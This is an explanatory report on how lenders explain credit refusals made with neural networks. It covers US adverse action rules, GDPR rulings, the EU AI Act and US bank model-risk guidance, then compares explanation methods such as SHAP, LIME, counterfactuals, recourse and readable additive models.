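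With the specific notice, the applicant can check the facts. They can ask for a correction if two of the overdrafts belong to someone else's account, or if the lender has counted a loan they have already repaid. The sample form has a box for high debts relative to income but none for overdrafts, so a lender using the form would have to write that reason under "Other". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* reminds lenders that any box they tick must be accurate for the individual applicant.

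The specific notice probably gives more detail than US law requires. "Recent overdrafts on your bank account" might well be enough, without the number or dates. Even the specific notice doesn't tell the applicant whether two overdrafts instead of three would have changed the decision, and US law doesn't require it to.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for a person to step in, give their side and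 contest the decision.

Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike an American adverse action notice, this explanation comes only if the applicant asks. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

Many lenders buy scores from credit bureaus, which made it unclear who owed these duties. The bureau could say that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could say that an employee made the decision and that it didn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The applicant could therefore be left without an explanation.

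The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

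The Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The bureau must then have a legal basis under Article 22 and answer requests for an explanation. A bank can't avoid these rules just by having an employee sign each refusal.

The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants below a certain score clearly meets the test. It's less clear whether the test covers a bureau score that is one of 300 inputs to the bank's own network and rarely changes the outcome. But the network's refusal would itself be an automated decision if no person had a real say in it, so the bank would have to provide the explanation.

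Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision. Member states had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

Giving applicants a right to human review on request requires far fewer staff than referring every borderline case. If a lender refuses 3,000 applicants a day and 2% of them ask for a review that takes 20 minutes, two or three employees could handle the work. But the reviewer needs the authority to change the result and more information than the PD and the cutoff, because an employee who sees only those can do little except repeat the refusal.

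### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the bureau to explain, and the dispute over its answer went through the Austrian data protection authority and several courts.

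The Court of Justice held that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough. Publishing all of a neural network's weights would not meet that standard either.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The lender in the earlier example might write that, with one overdraft instead of three, the applicant would have had a PD of 22% and been approved. The specific American notice leaves this information out. However, the American rules make the principal reasons available to every refused applicant, including those who would never think to ask about the logic of a computer program.

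### The trade-secret objection

Credit bureaus and lenders object that explanations could reveal valuable methods to competitors or help applicants manipulate their scores. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in 2014, when it ruled that the credit bureau SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula or weights.

The objection has some basis for simple models. A scorecard with ten inputs has only 11 numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. Someone with the exact inputs and PDs of 11 suitable applicants could calculate all 11 numbers. A network with millions of weights is much harder to copy this way, and an explanation of the main factors reveals far less than an exact PD.

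In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that trade secrets can justify limiting an explanation but don't automatically justify refusing one. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

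This is a sensible compromise, because applicants rarely need the formula. But someone whose lender claims secrecy may have to go through a lengthy legal process over a small loan. US law mostly avoids the conflict by requiring lenders to disclose the principal factors but not their weights. ECOA does not exempt a lender that can't name the factors because a supplier keeps its model secret.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

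The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. A network that estimates an applicant's probability of default is therefore high-risk, while one that only looks for invented identities is not. A lender can't avoid the classification by arguing that its scoring system does little harm, because the act's exemption for low-risk uses doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

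The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the act only if their design later changes significantly. Because lenders often replace their models, most may not benefit from this exception for long.

The act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own network is both provider and deployer.

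| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and check the quality of training data | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use |
| Write technical documentation and instructions | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff to oversee it |
| Test accuracy, robustness and security | Tell applicants that it is using the system |
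| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |

Human oversight under the AI Act differs from the GDPR's human review because staff can oversee a system by watching its overall results and stopping it when something looks wrong, without reconsidering any applicant's case. The act separately gives people affected by a high-risk system's decisions the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will matter most where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

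The AI Act gives supervisors more access than applicants. They can demand a system's technical documentation, and see its source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. Trade secrecy limits what supervisors may pass on, but a lender can't use it to withhold the model from them.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

US banks have no equivalent list of legal duties for credit models. Examiners work mainly from guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks) replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

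The guidance divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether the model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. For a credit model, the comparison can show that the predicted default probabilities need recalibrating. The regulators also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

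Assessing a neural network's design is the hardest part of reviewing it, because no theory explains why its particular weights should predict default. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could run a scorecard alongside its network and investigate the applicants on whom the two models disagree most.

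The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple decision rules. It therefore covers a bank's neural network but not its rule against lending to people with a recent bankruptcy, even if the rule causes more refusals. It also covers models from outside suppliers. The bank may never see the code for such a model, but it should still learn how the model works and check its results. Through these requirements, the guidance also affects companies that aren't banks, such as Upstart.

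The agencies state that they will not issue supervisory criticism to banks that don't follow this guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, so the remaining rules are more general.

*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks in routine examinations how they use AI in lending, what human oversight they have and whether they can shut a system down. Reuters' sources say the subject comes up in every examination. The article also quotes Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, who says lenders can't give "The AI said so" as the explanation for a refusal.

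### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised the agencies for leaving banks to work out the risks of such systems themselves. On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what federal law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary systems as well as very advanced ones.

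The OCC (2026) includes credit decisions in its list of uses, but a footnote refers examiners back to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic. A network that only outputs a PD therefore falls mainly under the April guidance, while a language model that reads pay slips and recommends decisions falls under the framework. A transaction model such as nuFormer is harder to place because its transformer learns to predict the next token, as generative models do. But the bank uses it only to produce a score, so examiners would probably apply the April guidance.

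The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on the harm a failure could cause, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a language model that can refuse loans would need closer oversight than one that summarises files for a loan officer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable requirements and consists largely of things a bank "may" do, such as requiring human approval before the system's output takes effect.

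Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also accuses the OCC of neglecting the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.

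The fair-lending criticism is the stronger of the two. The framework acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain and that banks' legal obligations haven't changed. But Morrison Foerster's summary of its compliance component mentions neither discrimination testing nor adverse action notices. The OCC had already removed disparate impact from its *Fair Lending* handbook for examiners in July 2025, so examiners have little written guidance that would lead them to ask about unequal outcomes. On responsibility, the framework says only that the board and senior management "may" set limits and assign duties, which is weaker than holding them accountable.

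In a separate report in November, Better Markets called for a guarantee that every adverse credit decision made with AI will be explained, and for independent audits of lending models. ECOA already entitles applicants to the principal reasons for a refusal, so the first proposal would add most if it required more detail or stronger enforcement. Independent audits would be a bigger change, since no general federal rule requires lenders to let outsiders test their models.

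## Methods for explaining a neural network's credit decision

A credit network outputs a probability of default but no reasons for it. To find the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender can analyse the trained network or instead use a model simple enough for people to read.

### Shapley values

Suppose the average applicant for the $10,000 loan has a PD of 10%. Another applicant has late payments and high card use. The late payments alone would raise the PD to 18% and the card use alone to 14%, but together they raise it to 30%, above the lender's 25% cutoff. How much each one adds to the 20-point rise depends on which one the lender counts first.

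| Order | Added by late payments | Added by card use |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 8 points | 12 points |
| Card use first | 16 points | 4 points |
| Average | 12 points | 8 points |

The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution to the model's score over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a credit decision, if late payments account for 12 points of a 20-point change in a refused applicant's score and card use accounts for the other 8, late payments are the main reason for the refusal.

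With *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the PD when the model receives only the applicant's values for *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in *S* come first and *j* comes next.

Popoola and Sheppard list the properties that make the method attractive. For example, the values always add up to the total change, two inputs with identical effects get equal values, and an input with no effect gets zero. Baesens and colleagues say SHAP, a family of programs that calculate or estimate these values, is now popular in the credit industry.

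Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Two inputs require four PDs, while 20 require about a million. Programs therefore usually estimate the values for a large network from a sample of sets. Another option is to train a second network to predict the values directly, which is fast enough for real-time use.

### Comparison groups and correlated inputs

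Some methods explain a credit decision by removing inputs and measuring how the network's output changes. The network can't run with blank inputs, so the lender fills them with other people's values, and the choice of people can change the main reason given for the decision. Suppose a model's probability of default (PD), in percent, is 7, plus 0.2 for each percentage point of the card limit in use, plus 5 for each late payment. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit and has two late payments has a PD of 33%. If the comparison group uses 20% of the limit and has no late payments, card use adds 12 points to the applicant's PD and late payments add 10, so card use is the main reason. If the group uses 50% and has no late payments, card use adds only 6 points, so late payments are the main reason.

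| Comparison | Card use | Late payments | PD | Points due to card use | Points due to late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 30% | 1 | 18% | 10 | 5 |
| Applicant who just passes | 65% | 1 | 25% | 3 | 5 |

Card use is the main reason in the first comparison and late payments in the second. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) says that US regulatory guidance allows lenders to use either comparison. In both rows, the points add up exactly to the difference in PD, but as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, an exact sum doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate comparison.

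Correlated inputs can also change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose card use contributes 10 points to a refusal and overdrafts contribute 7. If the developer replaces the card-use column with two nearly identical ones, such as current use and average use over three months, each may get 5 points. Overdrafts then rank first, although the predicted probability of default (PD) is the same.

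Lenders also have to decide how to fill in a missing input that is related to a known one. Drawing its value from the comparison group without regard to the known input can produce impossible applicants, such as someone whose card use is 80% today but has never exceeded 20%. Lenders can instead use typical values for people who share the known inputs, but this can attribute part of the PD to an input that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose the output depends on card use but not card debt, and the two always move together. Knowing either one raises the expected PD from 10% to 18%, so the 8-point increase is split equally, with 4 points attributed to each.

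### FinRegLab and Stanford's tests

Blattner and colleagues, from FinRegLab and Stanford, compared explanation tools on models trained with American credit bureau data. They used 3,000 credit card applicants whose probability of default was above 10% under an XGBoost model. Five companies' tools and four open-source tools each identified four inputs as the main drivers of each refusal.

Six of the nine tools used SHAP. The other three used LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

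Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers tested the tools in two indirect ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four named inputs. If the model would accept that neighbour, something else must have contributed to the refusal. In the change test, they improved the four inputs where possible and measured how far the probability of default fell.

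The table compares the LIME tools with the four SHAP tools that identified which inputs most increased the probability of default. The complex models were XGBoost and a neural network, each with hundreds of inputs.

| Tool | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Change in PD, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Change in PD, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
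| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On complex models, these SHAP tools did far better than random choice. LIME did only slightly better than random choice in the neighbour test and no better in the change test. It worked better on logistic regression, probably because it approximates a model with straight lines.

How a lender uses SHAP also matters. The other two SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the probability of default (PD). Such a ranking can list a long clean record among the reasons for a refusal, even though it counted in the applicant's favour. For these two tools, the complex models would have accepted roughly a fifth of the neighbours.

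Even good tools often gave different answers for the same applicant. On complex models, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four inputs. When the researchers grouped inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the average rose to 2.25. Some of that increase is bound to be chance, since fewer categories make agreement more likely.

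These results support using SHAP carefully but don't show that the resulting notices would be accurate. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input names, so they couldn't test how lenders turn inputs into the wording of a notice. Their models were also less refined than those lenders use.

### Disagreement and instability

An explanation tool that passes one test of accuracy can fail another. In the table above, LIME did better than SHAP on logistic regression in the change test but worse in the neighbour test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

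Suppose an applicant has overdrafts, late payments and high card use, and the late payments repeat much of what the overdrafts reveal.

| Problems on file | PD |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Overdrafts only | 26% |
| Card use only | 14% |
| All except overdrafts | 32% |
| All except card use | 28% |
| All three | 34% |

If the lender can name only one reason, the choice depends on which property of the model the lender measures. Overdrafts rank first on sufficiency, because they produce most of the probability of default (PD) on their own. Card use ranks first on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the PD by 6 points, compared with 2 for overdrafts.

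Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons, which ranks possible notices by the average Shapley value of the reasons they contain. The rules on notices supported some of the bank's choices but left others open. A lender that picks its test after seeing the results could choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

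Other recent studies have found that SHAP and LIME disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs on a credit dataset, but LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These are rankings across many borrowers, so they don't show how often individual applicants would get different reasons. Still, a lender can list only a few reasons, so the order of inputs can affect which ones an applicant receives.

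LIME's results also depend on which altered copies it happens to generate. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's explanations of the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of inputs more than dividing age into bands did. A lender that uses LIME should at least rerun it and check that the main reasons stay the same.

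Disagreement between models is less worrying, because two models can reject the same applicant because of different inputs. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks, while the ranks of others varied. The paper warns against treating an input with an unstable rank as a consistent driver of decisions. This advice is sensible when describing default in general, but a refusal notice has to explain the decision using the model that made it, even if the reasons would differ under another model.

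### Counterfactuals and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For the applicant with a PD of 33%, the lender could write "approved if card use were below 40%", because cutting card use from 80% to 40% lowers the PD by 8 points, to the 25% cutoff.

Telling applicants what they can change may be more useful than giving the main reason for a refusal. If a comparison with applicants who just pass shows that the main reason was late payments, naming them is accurate but gives no quick route to approval, because the applicant can't undo them. But a lender that mentioned only card use, because it is easier to change, would hide the main reason.

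A counterfactual also leaves out how to reach the target, whereas recourse is a set of steps that the applicant could realistically take. Those steps matter because one change can cause others. If the applicant pays off a card with a personal loan, card utilization falls but loan debt rises, so the estimated probability of default may barely change.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure how hard it is to get from refusal to approval. If δⱼ is the change in input *j* and cⱼ is the cost assigned to changing it, they look for the changes that minimise

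√(Σⱼ cⱼ δⱼ²)

while bringing the applicant to the cutoff. Inputs that the applicant can't change get an enormous cost. If all the other changes are possible, the smallest effort under a logistic regression is

(z − z₀) / √(Σⱼ wⱼ² / cⱼ)

where *z* is the applicant's total, z₀ is the total at the cutoff, and wⱼ is the weight on input *j*. An applicant twice as far from z₀ therefore needs twice the effort.

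One study trained logistic regressions on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Among borrowers the models would have refused, women needed more effort than men on average to get approved, even when the two groups had equal approval rates. The size of this gap varied considerably across the five runs. Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A version that also accounted for how one change can cause others cut it by more than 90%, but reduced AUC and increased expected losses.

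These borrowers had all received mortgages, so the refusals were hypothetical. The results also depend heavily on the effort assigned to each change. For one borrower with an income of $92,000, all five plans the method suggested required a co-borrower. One plan also raised income by about $7,000 and another by about $99,000, yet their effort scores were 0.159 and 0.160, although few people would find them equally difficult. Fang and colleagues describe such plans as illustrations rather than promises of approval.

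Recourse is even harder to find for complex models. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that could get each refused applicant approved within a year.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

For the large network, 43% of the suggested changes were bigger than any one-year change in the data. One tool got 73% of applicants approved, but it suggested an average of 538 changes. For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs that the same tool had given as reasons for the refusal.

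Some of these applicants were far above the cutoff, so no small change could have helped them. The test also overstates the difficulty when one action improves many inputs at once. For example, paying down a credit card lowers its balance, the share of its limit in use and the applicant's total debt. Advice about such actions may therefore be more practical than a list of separate inputs.

### Explaining a payment history

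The methods above assume that inputs have names, but the numbers in a transaction model's embedding have none. Blattner and colleagues tested only credit bureau data, so their results may not apply to transaction models.

A lender can attribute the decision to individual payments by deleting each one and rescoring the applicant. Suppose 20 gambling payments together add 9 points to the probability of default. Deleting any one of them might lower it by only 0.1, because the other 19 show the same habit. Shapley values would divide all 9 points among the payments, but each would get only about 0.45, so the gambling might not appear among the top four reasons. Missing payments are also hard to explain this way, because if the applicant's wages stopped two months ago, the lender has nothing to delete.

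Grouping payments into readable categories, such as wages, rent, loan payments, gambling, cash withdrawals and everything else, works better. The lender might replace each category in turn with the same category from an approved customer. This also accounts for missing wages, because adding regular wages would lower the probability of default (PD).

Six categories have only 64 combinations, so the lender can calculate their Shapley values exactly. Using 100 approved customers for comparison requires running the network 6,400 times. At the 11 milliseconds per score that Nubank's figures imply, the calculation would take about 70 seconds of processor time. That is too slow for an instant reply but fast enough for a notice sent later.

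*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large value for a group of inputs doesn't identify which input to name. A large value for "loan payments" could mean that the applicant has too many loans, pays too much each month or recently borrowed from a new lender. The swaps can also create implausible histories.

A third option is to use the network's output as one input to a readable model. For example, a scorecard could add up points for income, late payments and a "payment history score" from the network. The lender can then see how much the network's score contributed to each refusal. The other inputs explain most of the decision unless that contribution is large, in which case the lender still has to explain the network's score.

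The network's output is more useful for explaining a decision if it is meaningful by itself, like the payment forecasts from Slope's model. A lender can tell an applicant that it expects fewer payments from a major client, though the applicant may still ask what led to that prediction.

### Models readable by design

An additive model avoids the need for a separate explanation. It calculates

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

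and converts *z* into a PD as logistic regression does. Each *f* is a curve that a person can plot, such as one showing how risk rises with card use. The curves can be small neural networks, as long as each one receives a single input. The lender can read an input's exact contribution from its curve.

However, a purely additive model can't represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs. In the first example, late payments alone gave a PD of 18% and card use alone gave 14%. An additive model that matched those figures and the 10% average would give 24.3% for both together instead of 30%. With a cutoff of 25%, the lender would approve an applicant it should refuse. Developers can add a term for that pair of inputs and plot it as a grid, but each added pair makes the model harder to read.

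Medina-Olivares and colleagues designed findr as a compromise between a neural network and a logistic regression. It adds the outputs of the two before converting the sum to a probability of default. During training, it removes from the network any linear effect that the regression could express. Otherwise the network could capture part of an input's effect and make that input's regression weight misleading. The network can also receive other data, such as text or payment histories.

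The table shows the AUC of each model on eight credit datasets, without any fairness penalty. The last column is the share of the variation in *z* that comes from findr's readable part.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | findr | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% |
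| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 98% |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 81% |
| South German Credit | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% |
| MyHome | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 94% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 95% |

On six of the eight datasets, logistic regression scored at most 0.017 below the neural network, so a lender would lose little by using it instead. findr was never more than 0.007 below the network, but its readable part explained least on the two datasets where the network helped most. In the Taiwanese data, using only the readable part would have changed 8.4% of decisions. One input's weight was especially misleading, because for 47% of customers the probability of default fell when the weight implied it should rise.

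The 8.4% figure uses a cutoff of 50%, much higher than most lenders would choose. In the UK data, the readable part and the full model never disagreed at that cutoff, but only 4% of borrowers defaulted, so few could have had a PD near 50%. A lender would need to repeat the check at its own cutoff. The large gap on Give Me Some Credit may also exaggerate how much worse readable models perform, because the logistic regression fitted a straight line to each numeric variable. Scorecards usually divide these variables into bands, which lets them capture curved relationships.

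The main argument for readable models is that the explanation is part of the model. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that an approximation fitted afterwards can describe a network well overall and still be wrong about a particular applicant. Popoola and Sheppard add that researchers have built discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME explanations look fair. A supervisor who sees only the explanations could miss the discrimination. Readable models may also lose little accuracy, as Baesens and colleagues found when they reviewed earlier research.

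Defenders of complex models can reply that simpler models lose little accuracy on average but a lot on some datasets, and that a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. They can also point to FinRegLab's tests, in which the better SHAP tools passed the neighbour test more often on complex models than on logistic regression.

The case for readable models is strongest when all the data is already in a table. The lender can train both kinds of model and see whether the network's extra accuracy is worth having. The case is weaker for raw payment data, because turning it into named columns may lose information that the network could use.

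The main reason for a credit decision can depend on the comparison group even when the model is readable. This happened with the formula used earlier to compare applicants, which has only two inputs and no interactions. A lender with a simple scorecard therefore still has to choose a comparison group, and should record that choice and apply it consistently.
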